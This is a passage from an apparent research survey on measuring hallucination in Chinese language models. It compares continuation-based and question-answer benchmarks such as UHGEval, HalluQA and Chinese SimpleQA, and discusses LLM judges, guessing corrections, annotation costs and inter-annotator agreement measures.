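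To score general quality, the judge compares two continuations of the opening without seeing a human reference. Its instructions are to pick the more coherent one and to consider factual accuracy only if both are coherent. It might well prefer the invented remark by Alba's coach to Wang Dong's real sentence about the calendar, because the remark follows more naturally from a report of the team's poor prospects. UHGEval's selective test also gives models two continuations without a reference text, and most did little better than chance at picking the real one. The judge's preference therefore can't replace checking the continuations against the article.

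Tan and colleagues found a related bias in a smaller judge they trained, which at first favoured continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context. They corrected this by training it on pairs in which another model had deliberately spoiled the original text, and its validation scores rose above 90%. Because these errors were induced, the scores don't show how well the judge would recognise the mistakes models make when writing freely.

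Scoring continuations in pairs also requires many comparisons, since sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. When the researchers compared all the candidates with a single one instead, the trained models performed worse.

Training with the factual judge raised the small model's average score on five sets of factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6. Its score on continuations of ordinary web text rose from 36.6 to 63.5, while ordinary further training left it at 35.4. GPT-OSS-120B gave the rewards and also graded these continuations, so part of the gain may come from learning to write text that this judge scores highly. The judge doesn't explain all of the improvement, because accuracy also rose on TruthfulQA, an English test of common misconceptions that the researchers ran in multiple-choice form with no judge. Accuracy on its questions with a single right answer rose from 22.4% to 27.7%.

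## What Chinese question-answer benchmarks measure instead

A continuation is hard to score largely because the model chooses what to claim. In a question-answer benchmark, researchers choose which fact to test and record the correct answer before any model sees the question. For example, they might ask who Alba Berlin's head coach was on 4 March 2015 and record "Saša Obradović". They can then mark "John Cummings" wrong and count "I don't know" separately. The model's errors are still spontaneous, because nobody asks it to make them.

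The best argument for this format is that it compares models fairly, because every model has to state the same fact. No model can gain by writing about the fixture calendar while another risks naming a coach. Researchers can also repeat a question after giving the model search results or more time to reason, and see how that one change affects the answers. If a reference answer is wrong, they can correct it once and regrade every model. UHGEval's generative test has none of these advantages, because each model chooses what to write about and a change to the prompt may change that choice.

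In return, the researchers learn nothing about claims they didn't think to ask for.

### HalluQA's trick questions and hard facts

HalluQA was the larger of the two Chinese benchmarks that Liang and colleagues knew of in 2023. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes its 450 questions, which test for two kinds of error. The 206 knowledge questions test for factual errors, such as getting wrong what triggered the third-century Battle of Yiling (the death of the general Guan Yu). The other 244 test for imitative falsehoods, in which a model repeats a myth or misconception from its training text. One asks what kind of tree is on the moon. A model that answers "osmanthus", as in the Chinese legend, is wrong, because nobody has found plants there.

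Of these 244 misleading questions, 69 form a harder group that draws on trick questions popular on the Chinese internet. One asks whether it is all right to wish a grandfather "a long life of a hundred years" at his hundredth birthday party. According to the reference answer, this may not be appropriate, since he is already a hundred. A model that gets this wrong has made a mistake of tact or arithmetic rather than shown a false belief about the world.

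HalluQA is adversarial, meaning the researchers kept only questions that models had already failed. They kept an ordinary misleading question only if GLM-130B repeated a falsehood in three of five attempts, and a knowledge question only if ChatGPT and the Chinese model Puyu each answered wrongly at least three times out of five. Ten graduate interns collected about 1,000 knowledge questions this way, and an expert reduced them to 206.

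A model's score is its non-hallucination rate, the share of its answers that contain no hallucination. Of the 24 models tested, 18 scored below 50%. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Misleading | Misleading, harder | Knowledge | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Bot, with web search | 70.86% | 46.38% | 75.73% | 69.33% |
| Baichuan2-53B, with web search | 59.43% | 43.48% | 83.98% | 68.22% |
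| GPT-4-0613 | 76.00% | 57.97% | 32.04% | 53.11% |
| Qwen-14B, chat version | 75.43% | 23.19% | 30.58% | 46.89% |
| Baichuan2-13B, chat version | 61.71% | 24.64% | 32.04% | 42.44% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 66.29% | 30.43% | 19.42% | 39.33% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 55.43% | 23.19% | 21.36% | 34.89% |
| Baichuan2-13B, before chat training | 23.43% | 24.64% | 45.63% | 33.78% |

These figures come from questions chosen to make earlier models fail, so, like UHGEval's counts, they don't measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. The selection also disadvantages some models more than others. GPT-3.5 was the version of ChatGPT used to select questions, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may explain its low score.

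Knowledge questions and misleading questions measure different abilities. On knowledge questions, the four assistants that the researchers class as having web search averaged 75%, while the twelve chat models without it averaged 27%. On the ordinary misleading questions, the averages were 63% and 61%, so search did little to help models notice a trick. Search may not account for the whole gap on knowledge questions, because the two groups contain different models.

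On HalluQA, chat training raised Baichuan2-13B's score on ordinary misleading questions from 23.43% to 61.71% but lowered its knowledge score from 45.63% to 32.04%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model loses some knowledge when it is trained to behave like an assistant. The scoring rules could also explain the drop. They count a refusal as a hallucination unless the reference answer says that the question can't be answered, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the relevant knowledge. If chat training made Baichuan refuse more often, its knowledge score would have fallen even if it had lost no knowledge. HalluQA therefore rewards guessing, as UHGEval's generative test does, although its fixed questions would have made refusals easy to count separately.

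### GPT-4 as the judge of short answers

Models answer HalluQA's questions in free text, so Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4-0613 to compare each answer with the correct ones. GPT-4 judged each answer five times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. To check this method, they judged 600 answers themselves, which six models had given to 100 of the questions. They agreed with GPT-4's majority verdict on 93.5% of the answers, only slightly more than the 93.33% for a single judgement.

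If about half of these answers contained hallucinations, as the six models' overall scores suggest, two judges who labelled at random would agree about 50% of the time. Correcting for this gives a high agreement score of about 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raw agreement was higher for knowledge questions (97%) than for the harder misleading ones (about 90%), where the listed answers may not cover every acceptable reply.

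Agreement between the judge and the researchers also varied by model, from 98% for Baichuan2-13B before chat training to 86% for Baichuan2-53B. At the top of the HalluQA ranking, ERNIE-Bot leads Baichuan2-53B by 1.1 points, which is too little to show which model was better. The judge and the researchers disagreed on 14% of Baichuan2-53B's answers, and with 450 questions each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

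ChineseFactEval, also from 2023, has 125 questions across seven domains. According to Cheng and colleagues, people grade every answer with help from fact-checking software, rather than relying on an automatic judge. Human grading is practical with so few questions, but the small sample makes the scores imprecise. For a model that gets half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way with 125 questions, 5 points with 450 and 2 points with 3,000.

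### Three thousand questions with one answer each

*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), built by Alibaba researchers, follows the design of SimpleQA, an English benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. The Chinese benchmark has 3,000 questions on 99 subjects, and the answers average about six tokens. One question asks which ethnic minority mainly celebrates the Xiqian festival, and the answer is the Xibe.

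A language model wrote the questions from sources such as Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopaedia. Each question had to have a single answer that would never change and that people could have found by the end of 2023. These rules exclude questions about who is currently president of a country, because the answer can change, and about who wrote *Dream of the Red Chamber*, because scholars disagree.

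The researchers started with 10,000 questions. They removed about 2,840 after checks by a language model and against web search results, then another 3,690 that five models had all answered correctly. Two human annotators independently answered each remaining question, each citing at least two web pages from authoritative sources, and a third settled any disagreement. The final set has about 3,000 questions.

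The difficulty filter has a large effect on the scores. Baichuan2-7B, one of the five models used for filtering, answered only 12.5% of the final questions correctly. But it had also answered all 3,690 discarded questions correctly. If the human reviewers removed easy and hard questions equally often, it would have scored roughly

(3,690 + 0.125 × 3,470) ÷ 7,160 ≈ 58%

on the questions that reached the filter. The same calculation raises GPT-4o from 59.3% to about 80%. The published figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but a score of 12.5% doesn't mean that Baichuan2-7B gets seven out of eight factual questions wrong in ordinary use.

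### Counting refusals separately

He and colleagues use GPT-4o to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or "not attempted". A correct answer contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect answer contradicts the reference, and a "not attempted" answer neither gives it in full nor contradicts it. They calculate accuracy on attempted questions and an F-score, the harmonic mean of that accuracy and the share of all questions answered correctly. The table shows five of the 41 models they tested.

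| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct when attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 63.8% | 12.2% | 24.0% | 72.7% | 67.9 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 61.9% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 69.1% | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 1.4% | 39.3% | 60.1% | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 63.6% | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.2% | 12.8% | 71.0% | 18.6% | 17.3 |

The results for Claude and GPT-4o show why the separate count is useful. GPT-4o's share of correct answers was 13 percentage points higher, but it also gave about 50% more wrong answers than Claude, which declined more than a quarter of the questions. A quiz contestant would prefer GPT-4o, while an editor who has to check every date might prefer Claude, and she couldn't see why from HalluQA's rate or a simple percentage of correct answers.

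The F-score only partly discourages guessing. If a model attempts a of N questions and gets c right, the formula simplifies to

F = 2c ÷ (N + a).

An extra guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above F ÷ 2. For o1-preview that threshold is 34%, so guessing would raise its expected score even on some questions where it was more likely to be wrong than right. A newsroom would want a much higher threshold.

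The fixed answers in Chinese SimpleQA also help show whether models get figures wrong more often or annotators just notice wrong figures more easily, which UHGEval's labels left open. The judge has the correct answer to every question, so it should catch wrong names at least as reliably as wrong numbers. All four models in the comparison by type of answer still did worst on dates and numbers. For example, o1-preview scored 62.4 on dates and 60.1 on numbers, against 74.8 on people. This result supports the idea that models get figures wrong more often, though the questions about numbers may have been harder.

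### Search results narrow the gaps between models

He and colleagues asked seven models the same questions with and without Google search results in the prompt.

| Model | F-score without search | F-score with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.3 | 72.5 |

With retrieval, wrong answers fell from 39.3% to 13.2% for GPT-4o and from 71.0% to 20.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. The gap between these two models shrank from 42.4 points to 9.3. The benefit of retrieval is clear because each model was tested with and without it, a control that CRUD-RAG's experiments lacked.

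It is also probably larger than a journalist should expect. The questions came from online encyclopaedias that a search engine finds easily, and the researchers had deleted every question for which the search results contradicted one another. Reports on a breaking story often contradict one another, and the encyclopaedias have no article on it yet.

### Chinese and English questions rank models differently

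Twelve models had scores on both the English SimpleQA and the Chinese benchmark. He and colleagues found that o1-preview came first on both, but Doubao-pro-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, rose from twelfth in English to second in Chinese. GPT-4 fell from third to ninth. The rank correlation between the two lists is only about 0.31, so in 2024 an English ranking was a poor predictor of how well a model would answer Chinese questions.

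The difference comes at least partly from the subject matter. One of Chinese SimpleQA's six topics is Chinese culture, and the benchmark isn't a translation of the English test. Doubao's F-score on Chinese culture was 61.8, compared with 45.7 for o1-preview and 39.4 for GPT-4o, but o1-preview led Doubao 72.4 to 69.0 on engineering and technology. Asking the same questions in both languages would separate knowledge of China from skill in Chinese.

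The newest scores come from the technical report for a Chinese model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the model's developer ran the tests. The table lists scores on Chinese SimpleQA alongside those on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the English benchmark.

| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | SimpleQA-Verified (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.4% | 57.9% |
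| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75.9% | 36.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.0% | 38.1% |

The best score on the Chinese test has risen by 22 points since o1-preview's 63.8%. The models now rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. The Chinese models still do relatively better on Chinese questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails Gemini by 1.5 points in Chinese and almost 18 in English, and Kimi, another Chinese model, trails GPT-5.4 by about 1 point in Chinese and 8 in English. The bottom four models are within two points of one another on the Chinese test, so it no longer separates them well.

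Some of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 75.8% when it answered directly and 84.4% at its maximum reasoning effort. He and colleagues saw no such benefit in 2024. When they prompted four Qwen models to recall relevant facts or think step by step, the scores changed by less than three points. Reasoning can't supply a fact a model never learned, but it may help the model retrieve one it learned poorly. The questions have also been public since late 2024, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

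The table in *DeepSeek-V4* reports only the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt, so refusals count as errors. If a model missed 24% of the questions, readers can't tell whether it invented an answer to each one it missed or declined to answer most of them. The newest scores therefore lack the original benchmark's most useful feature for measuring hallucination, which is that it separates refusals from wrong answers.

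Scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable either. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another model report, describes a version of the test with five worked examples and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. When He and colleagues tried five judges, the ranking of six models stayed the same, but one model's score ranged from 35.7 to 49.8. A difference of a few points between two reports could therefore come entirely from the judge.

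### What guessing does to multiple choice

Many Chinese tests give the model options to choose from, which removes the need for a judge but makes the questions easier. In a study by He and colleagues, nine models answered about 300 exam questions from C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark, with and without the options. Qwen-Max's score fell from 84.89% to 66.77% when it had to answer in its own words, and ChatGLM3-6B's fell from 47.73% to 19.34%.

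Lucky guesses explain part of why models score higher when given options. With four options, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest would score k + (1 − k) ÷ 4. For ChatGLM3-6B that gives a k of about 30%, well above the 19.34% it reached without options. The options probably also help the model recognise an answer it couldn't have produced, or rule out ones that look wrong.

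In *C-FAITH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on hallucination rates. They had a language model write questions from 1,399 Chinese documents and turn them into three formats. The table gives GPT-4o's results, corrected for guessing. The correction assumes that every wrong answer was a random guess, so dividing the model's hallucination rate by the rate for pure guessing gives the share of questions on which it guessed.

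| Format | GPT-4o's hallucination rate | Rate for pure guessing | Share not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 25.17% | close to 100% | about 25% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 10.40% | 75% | 14% |
| True or false | 14.30% | 50% | 29% |

Before the correction, true-or-false questions seem to produce far fewer hallucinations than free answers, but after it they produce slightly more. Multiple choice remains the easiest format, but its question set also differs, because the researchers kept only questions whose three wrong options were distinct. C-FAITH's formats therefore share documents but not all questions, so He and colleagues' comparison is cleaner.

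Multiple choice can also be too easy to separate good models. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint that tests models on traditional Chinese culture, every Chinese model scored 100% on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Kimi-K2 had the highest short-answer score, 82.76%. That percentage fits 24 correct answers out of 29, so the test may well have been too small for a precise ranking.

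### One match, as a continuation and as a question

To grade the continuation about John Cummings and the Alba Berlin match, a checker has to pick out the name, find out who coached Alba that day, and decide how to treat a promise that nobody can confirm. If a model is instead asked directly who the coach was, it has to give a name or decline, and a judge with the reference answer can grade the reply in seconds.

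But even if the model correctly named Obradović in answer to the question, it could still invent a quotation for him in the article. Researchers couldn't turn that quotation into a question with an agreed answer, because there is no record of him saying it. Conversely, if the model continued the story by writing about the league's calendar, as Wang did, the text wouldn't show whether it knew who the coach was.

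| | Free continuation | Open question | Multiple choice or true/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the model chooses to make | Included | Mostly missed | Missed |
| Grading | Hard, because a checker must find and verify each claim | Easy when the answer is short and unique | Automatic |
| Declining to answer | Possible, but UHGEval's metrics penalise it | Easy to count separately | Impossible without an extra option |
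| Cost per item | New labels for each new text | High for writing the question, low for each answer | Also needs plausible wrong options, but no judge |
| Ageing | Fresh articles can replace old ones | Questions leak into training data and become easier | The same |
| Closest newsroom task | Drafting, though without notes | Looking up a background fact | None |

The amount of work per model depends on how many models researchers want to test. A single Chinese SimpleQA question may need the work of two or three people, but after that, testing a new model takes only 3,000 short judgements by software. UHGEval's labels can also be reused for new models, but only in its recognition tests. Longer answers are harder to judge even when the question is fixed, as in the later Chinese benchmark LongHalluQA.

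Adversarial questions become outdated especially quickly because they depend on the weaknesses of particular models. Cheng and colleagues noticed this in TruthfulQA, which was designed to mislead models without chat training. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave truthful and informative answers to 28.64% of its questions before chat training and 67.07% after. HalluQA's trick questions target models from 2023 and have probably become easier in the same way.

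News is also the subject that these question sets cover least. A question about who coached Alba on a given date would satisfy Chinese SimpleQA's rule that answers must never change, but Chinese SimpleQA filtered out source texts that were too specific, and a report on a minor basketball match would probably be one of them. Its questions test encyclopaedic knowledge more than the small everyday events of general news, the category where the models tested in UHGEval did worst on average.

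Despite these differences, the two kinds of test ranked the models of 2023 similarly. Five models took both HalluQA and UHGEval without web search: GPT-4-0613, Qwen-14B, Baichuan2-13B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and ChatGLM2-6B. HalluQA and UHGEval's selective test both rank them in that order. The ranking by kwPrec, which scores the models' own writing, differs only by two swaps between neighbours. Five models is a small sample, and some of their scores are too close to separate. The models also differ so much in general ability that almost any test of knowledge might have ranked them similarly, so the match is weak evidence that a model's answers to questions predict how much it will invent in an article.

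## What human labelling of free-form text costs and how reliable it is

UHGEval's two recognition tests can be no more reliable than the labels on its continuations. Liang and colleagues describe the labelling work in some detail but give little evidence of how consistent the labels are.

### Nine annotators and 22 days

Nine annotators, including Xinhua staff, checked the labels GPT-4 had proposed. All were native Chinese speakers with at least a master's degree in journalism. Three more people, from the engineering team and Xinhua's journalism experts, supervised the work and reviewed its quality. The process took 22 days. The annotators received a normal salary plus 3 RMB per item, and an item took about 40 seconds.

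GPT-4 had flagged 8,314 continuations for them to check. If they earned the bonus on all of these, the sums are

8,314 × 40 seconds ≈ 92 hours

8,314 × 3 RMB ≈ 25,000 RMB,

or about US$3,500 at the exchange rate of late 2023. Because the annotators rejected many items, each of the 5,141 in the finished dataset took about 65 seconds of checking and 4.85 RMB. If only accepted items earned the bonus, the total falls to about 15,400 RMB.

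This probably leaves out most of the real cost. It doesn't include salaries, the reviewers' time, the use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or the discussions the annotators joined throughout the project. Spread over nine people and 22 days, 92 hours is 28 minutes per person per day. If all nine had worked eight hours a day, the total would have been almost 1,600 hours, 17 times as much. The true figure must lie between the two.

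Forty seconds is also very little time for the task. An opening, a continuation and the rest of the article come to about 780 Chinese characters, not counting GPT-4's labels and reasons. Reading them in 40 seconds would require a speed of almost 1,200 characters a minute, far faster than most people read. The annotators more likely searched the article for the words GPT-4 had marked, which is a reasonable way to check a match score but makes it easy to overlook errors that GPT-4 missed.

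### What others spent

Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked much more of their annotators in *ANAH*, a dataset of about 4,400 answers in Chinese and English, written by language models and labelled sentence by sentence. For each sentence, an annotator finds the relevant passage in a reference document, decides whether the sentence agrees with it, contradicts it or goes beyond it, and corrects the sentence if necessary. This typically takes 20 minutes per answer, or about seven minutes per sentence. To reduce that labour, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the annotations, so the people who corrected the drafts may have worked faster.

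At seven minutes per sentence, labelling UHGEval's 8,314 items would have taken about 1,000 hours even if every continuation were a single sentence. But the dataset would have recorded the evidence for each label, so later researchers could have checked the labels without repeating the search.

*MedHalu* (2024), a collection of answers to health questions, falls between the two. Researchers hired 30 people with degrees in health or medicine at US$18 an hour. Three of them judged each set of 50 answers, and each person had two hours to judge the set, name the type of any error and mark the words involved. That allows each expert 2.4 minutes per answer and costs US$2.16 per answer for all three.

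At 40 seconds an item, UHGEval's bonus works out at 270 RMB an hour, or about US$37. Xinhua's staff would then be earning twice as much as medical experts in Britain, on top of their salaries, which would be surprising. The simplest explanation is that the 40 seconds cover only the final check, not the work around it.

Hiring three annotators per item also lets researchers measure disagreement, but doing this for the whole dataset is expensive. Three independent checks of all 8,314 items would have raised UHGEval's bonuses to about 75,000 RMB. Measuring agreement on a sample is much cheaper. Having a second annotator check 500 items would have taken under six hours and cost 1,500 RMB.

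### What nobody checked

The annotators confirmed 61.8% of GPT-4's warnings, but they also rejected texts for being repetitive or off-genre, so GPT-4's precision (the share of its warnings that were right) could be higher. A count of rejections by reason would have shown whether it was.

It is harder to estimate how many hallucinations GPT-4 missed, because nobody checked the 9,189 continuations it cleared. If one in ten contained a hallucination, the project discarded about 900 usable items. The possible loss of variety matters more than the number lost, because the errors GPT-4 missed even when given the article may be the most subtle ones. Annotators could have checked a random sample of 300 in a little over three hours. If they had found errors in 10% of the sample, the 95% margin of error would have been about 3.4 percentage points.

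*TofuEval* (2024), which covers summaries of interviews and meetings, had a similar limitation. Its annotators disagreed a lot about whether summaries were accurate, so the researchers reviewed the written explanations for errors and removed the false alarms. They hid the name of the model behind each summary to avoid bias. The review makes the "error" labels more reliable, but it can't recover errors that no annotator reported.

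Liang and colleagues do not report inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often independent labellers gave the same label. They also do not say whether two people ever labelled the same item, or how many labels the three reviewers changed. They acknowledge that labelling errors may remain and invite other developers to help correct them.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

The annotators could see GPT-4's verdict and reasons while they worked, which saves time but can sway their judgement. An annotator who reads GPT-4's objection to "developed" in the Jiangsu sentence will look for evidence in Li Xiang's article, find none and agree. Without the explanation, the same annotator might have asked whether the sentence was wrong, and let it pass. Nothing draws the annotator's attention to words that GPT-4 has accepted. A bonus for each item further encourages agreement, since accepting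 a label is quicker than contesting it.

The effect also makes agreement scores look better than they are. Suppose two annotators would agree with each other, and with GPT-4, on 75% of items if they worked without its labels. Now suppose that each simply accepts GPT-4's label on a random half of the items. They both do so on a quarter of all items and agree on every one of those. On the rest they still agree 75% of the time, so their total agreement is

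0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 75% ≈ 81%.

The two annotators' agreement has risen by six points, although neither has looked at anything more carefully. If UHGEval had reported an agreement score from annotators who all saw GPT-4's labels, readers would have had to discount it for this reason.

The annotators rejected 38% of the items GPT-4 flagged, so they were willing to overrule it. But this rate doesn't measure how much the explanations influenced their labels. Researchers could measure that by giving half the annotators only the article and keywords, then comparing the two groups' labels.

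It is safer for annotators to discuss disagreements only after each has labelled alone. For *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of English summaries by recent models, annotators labelled independently in one round and then met to discuss their differences. The researchers encouraged them to keep their labels if they were confident, so the discussion didn't force agreement.

### Why people disagree about free text

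Annotators would still disagree to some extent even with unlimited time. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHEEP, a collection of 20,000 texts about photographs, a quarter of them in Chinese. Five models that can process images wrote 18,400, and people wrote the other 1,600, making deliberate errors. Annotators marked the exact characters they considered hallucinated and sorted the errors into five types.

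*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints the labels for one English text about a photograph of protest banners, showing where three annotators agreed and where they didn't. The model wrote that the banner "includes mathematical symbols such as a fraction" and that a "yellow smiley face" might stand for "positive values or demands".

| Words in the model's text | Annotators who marked them |
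|---|---|
| "smiley" | 3 of 3 |
| "positive" | 3 of 3 |
| "values or demands" | 2 of 3 |
| "contrasting" (describing the face's effect) | 1 of 3 |
| "mathematical symbols such as…" | 2 of 3 |
| "includes", just before it | 1 of 3 |

All the annotators noticed the problem with the face, but they disagreed about where the error ended. The two who objected to the mathematical symbols started their marks one word apart. Either starting point is reasonable, but a score that compares labels character by character counts the difference as disagreement.

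UHGEval's annotators never had to decide where an error began, because they judged ready-made keywords. This should make their labels more consistent.

One error can also lead to another. In the banner text, the description of the values as "positive" follows from the earlier description of the face as "smiley", and annotators must decide whether to count one error or two. UHGEval's rule of marking as few words as possible helps within a sentence, but it doesn't cover how to count a later claim that would have been reasonable if an earlier one had been true.

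Such chains may be common. In ANAH's Chinese answers, 52.5% of sentences that followed a hallucination were also hallucinated, compared with 17.2% of those that followed only accurate text. Ji and colleagues conclude that hallucinations accumulate as an answer goes on. But half of ANAH's answers came from GPT-3.5 with a reference document and half from a weaker model without one. In Chinese, about 24% of the sentences in the first group were hallucinated, against 64% in the second. If the researchers pooled the two groups, some of the gap would appear even if no error caused another, because answers with early errors would more often come from the weaker model, whose later sentences are more likely to be wrong anyway.

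The hardest decision is whether a claim is false or merely unsupported. In ANAH, one answer says the Persian mathematician Omar Khayyam wrote a "Treatise on the Circumference of a Circle". The annotation labels this contradictory because the reference document lists a work on dividing a quadrant of a circle. But the document says only that his surviving works *include* those listed. A stricter annotator could reasonably call the title unverifiable, since Khayyam might have written a book that isn't listed or hasn't survived.

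GPT-4 and human annotators agreed least often on unverifiable sentences, with a consistency of 75.7%, compared with 83.7% for contradictory sentences and 90.2% for accurate ones. The annotators had GPT-4's drafts to work from, so these figures may be too high and don't measure agreement between independent people. The order is still relevant to UHGEval, because its selection rule favoured additions to the article, which are typically unverifiable. Unverifiable sentences were also more common than contradictory ones in ANAH, at 36% against 28% of the Chinese sentences that the weaker model wrote without a reference.

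Agreement measures only whether annotators apply a standard consistently, so they can also agree on a factually wrong label if the standard is wrong. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a detection system built with SHEEP, notes that models sometimes correctly inferred where a photograph was taken, but annotators marked the place as a hallucination because the picture didn't show its name.

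### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items that two people label the same way. It flatters them when one label is much more common than the other, because they will then often match by accident. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

As with the score for HalluQA's judge, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, scores from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement and higher scores as almost perfect.

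The table shows two invented cases in which annotators A and B each judge 100 continuations.

| | Even mix | Lopsided mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a hallucination | 50 | 78 |
| Neither does | 30 | 2 |
| Only A does | 10 | 10 |
| Only B does | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

In the even mix, each annotator finds a hallucination in 60 of the 100 items. By chance, both would find one in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of items and neither would in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so chance agreement is 52%. κ is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.58. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more annotators.

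Krippendorff's alpha (α) starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The two annotators produced 200 labels, 120 "hallucination" and 80 "not hallucination". Two of these labels drawn at random would differ in 2 × 120 × 80 ÷ (200 × 199) = 48.2% of cases. The annotators disagreed on 20% of items, so α is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.482, or 0.59. Researchers can use α with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and can count a small disagreement as less serious than a complete contradiction.

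In the lopsided mix, A and B agree just as often, but κ and α fall almost to zero. *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, therefore used Gwet's AC1, which changes much less when one label is common. At least two of three annotators found hallucinations in 96% of its answers and 98% of its summaries. But AC1 can also overstate agreement. In the lopsided case it is 0.75, although A and B agreed on only 2 of the 22 items that either of them marked as free of hallucinations.

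UHGEval's annotators accepted 62% of the items, which is close to an even split, so κ or α would have been easy to interpret.

### Agreement in other projects

Several projects measured agreement on errors that models had made spontaneously. Li and colleagues had three people decide whether each of HaluEval's 5,000 free-form answers contained a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues asked annotators to label the words in summaries of BBC articles as faithful to the article, misrepresenting it, or adding to it, and to judge factual accuracy separately. *FaithBench* and *TofuEval* also cover summaries.

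Other studies measured the reliability of human labelling on deliberately introduced errors. Zhang and colleagues had three Chinese students check samples of C-FAITH's short answers, planted errors and error types. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), researchers edited texts in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi to introduce errors, and two native speakers of each language judged the results.

| Source | What people judged | Errors | Measure | Agreement |
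|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Whole answers, yes or no | Spontaneous | Fleiss's κ | 0.81 |
| Maynez and colleagues | Factual accuracy | Spontaneous | Fleiss's κ | 0.81–1.00 |
| Maynez and colleagues | Words, three categories | Spontaneous | Fleiss's κ | 0.61–0.80 |
| *FaithBench* | Whole summaries, two categories | Spontaneous | α | 0.68 |
| *TofuEval* | Factual consistency of summaries | Spontaneous | Cohen's κ | 0.34 and 0.42 |
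| Zhang and colleagues | Short Chinese answers, errors and types | Induced | α | 0.71–0.89 |
| *Halluverse-M^3* | Presence and type of error | Induced | Cohen's κ | 0.74–0.83 |
| *PerHalluEval* | Answers and summaries, yes or no | Induced | AC1 | 0.89 and 0.91 |

Agreement on induced errors is high in every project, while agreement on spontaneous errors ranges from fair to almost perfect. The tasks and measures differ too much for the table to prove that induced errors are easier to label. SHEEP allows a better comparison because it contains both kinds. Mickus and colleagues found higher agreement on its texts that people had written with deliberate errors, probably because a person who plants an error usually has a definite change in mind. High agreement on an induced dataset is therefore little reason to expect high agreement on UHGEval's labels.

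Some of the high scores also need qualification. Li and colleagues chose the 30 labellers who agreed best with the researchers on a trial set. That probably improved the labelling, but it also means that κ measures agreement among people who already shared one view of what a hallucination is. The experts for *MedHalu* reached a κ of 0.83, but *MedHalu* describes this as agreement between the experts and the generated answers, rather than among the experts. This seems to mean that the experts' labels were compared with the errors the researchers had intended.

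The C-FAITH scores depend on very few cases. After software had filtered the planted errors, the three students judged 99% of a sample of 300 to be real errors, so about three failed. A single dissenting vote among the 900 would have lowered α from 1, which is perfect agreement, to about 0.9. The published 0.89 is consistent with excellent agreement, but a few different votes could have produced a much lower number.

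Training and clear questions can improve agreement. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on the accuracy of summaries, found in a pilot study that crowd workers often disagreed about incoherent sentences. It then had workers decide whether a sentence made sense before asking whether it was accurate. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) reports a κ of 0.86 between crowd workers and an expert. An earlier project had reached at most 0.74, even with more than nine workers per item. UHGEval benefits from similar precautions. Its ranking rule removed the least fluent texts, and its annotators were trained journalists who discussed the work.

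### Whether finer labels reduce agreement

Agreement usually falls when annotators have more categories to choose from. In *FaithBench*, α was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly unacceptable. It fell to 0.68 when the researchers added harmless ("benign") hallucinations to the consistent group, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third category. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), three annotators compared pairs of summaries for accuracy. κ was 0.31 with four possible verdicts and 0.62 among the cases where all three had named a winner.

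Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of categories, because the higher scores leave out borderline cases, which are harder to judge under any scheme. To isolate it, researchers would have to give the same items to two groups, one using two categories and the other four. C-FAITH comes closer, because the students judged similar samples for all three questions, but its results are mixed. On filtered data, agreement was lowest for the type of error, at 0.71. On unfiltered data, it was slightly higher for the type (0.82) than for whether the planted error was really an error (0.79).

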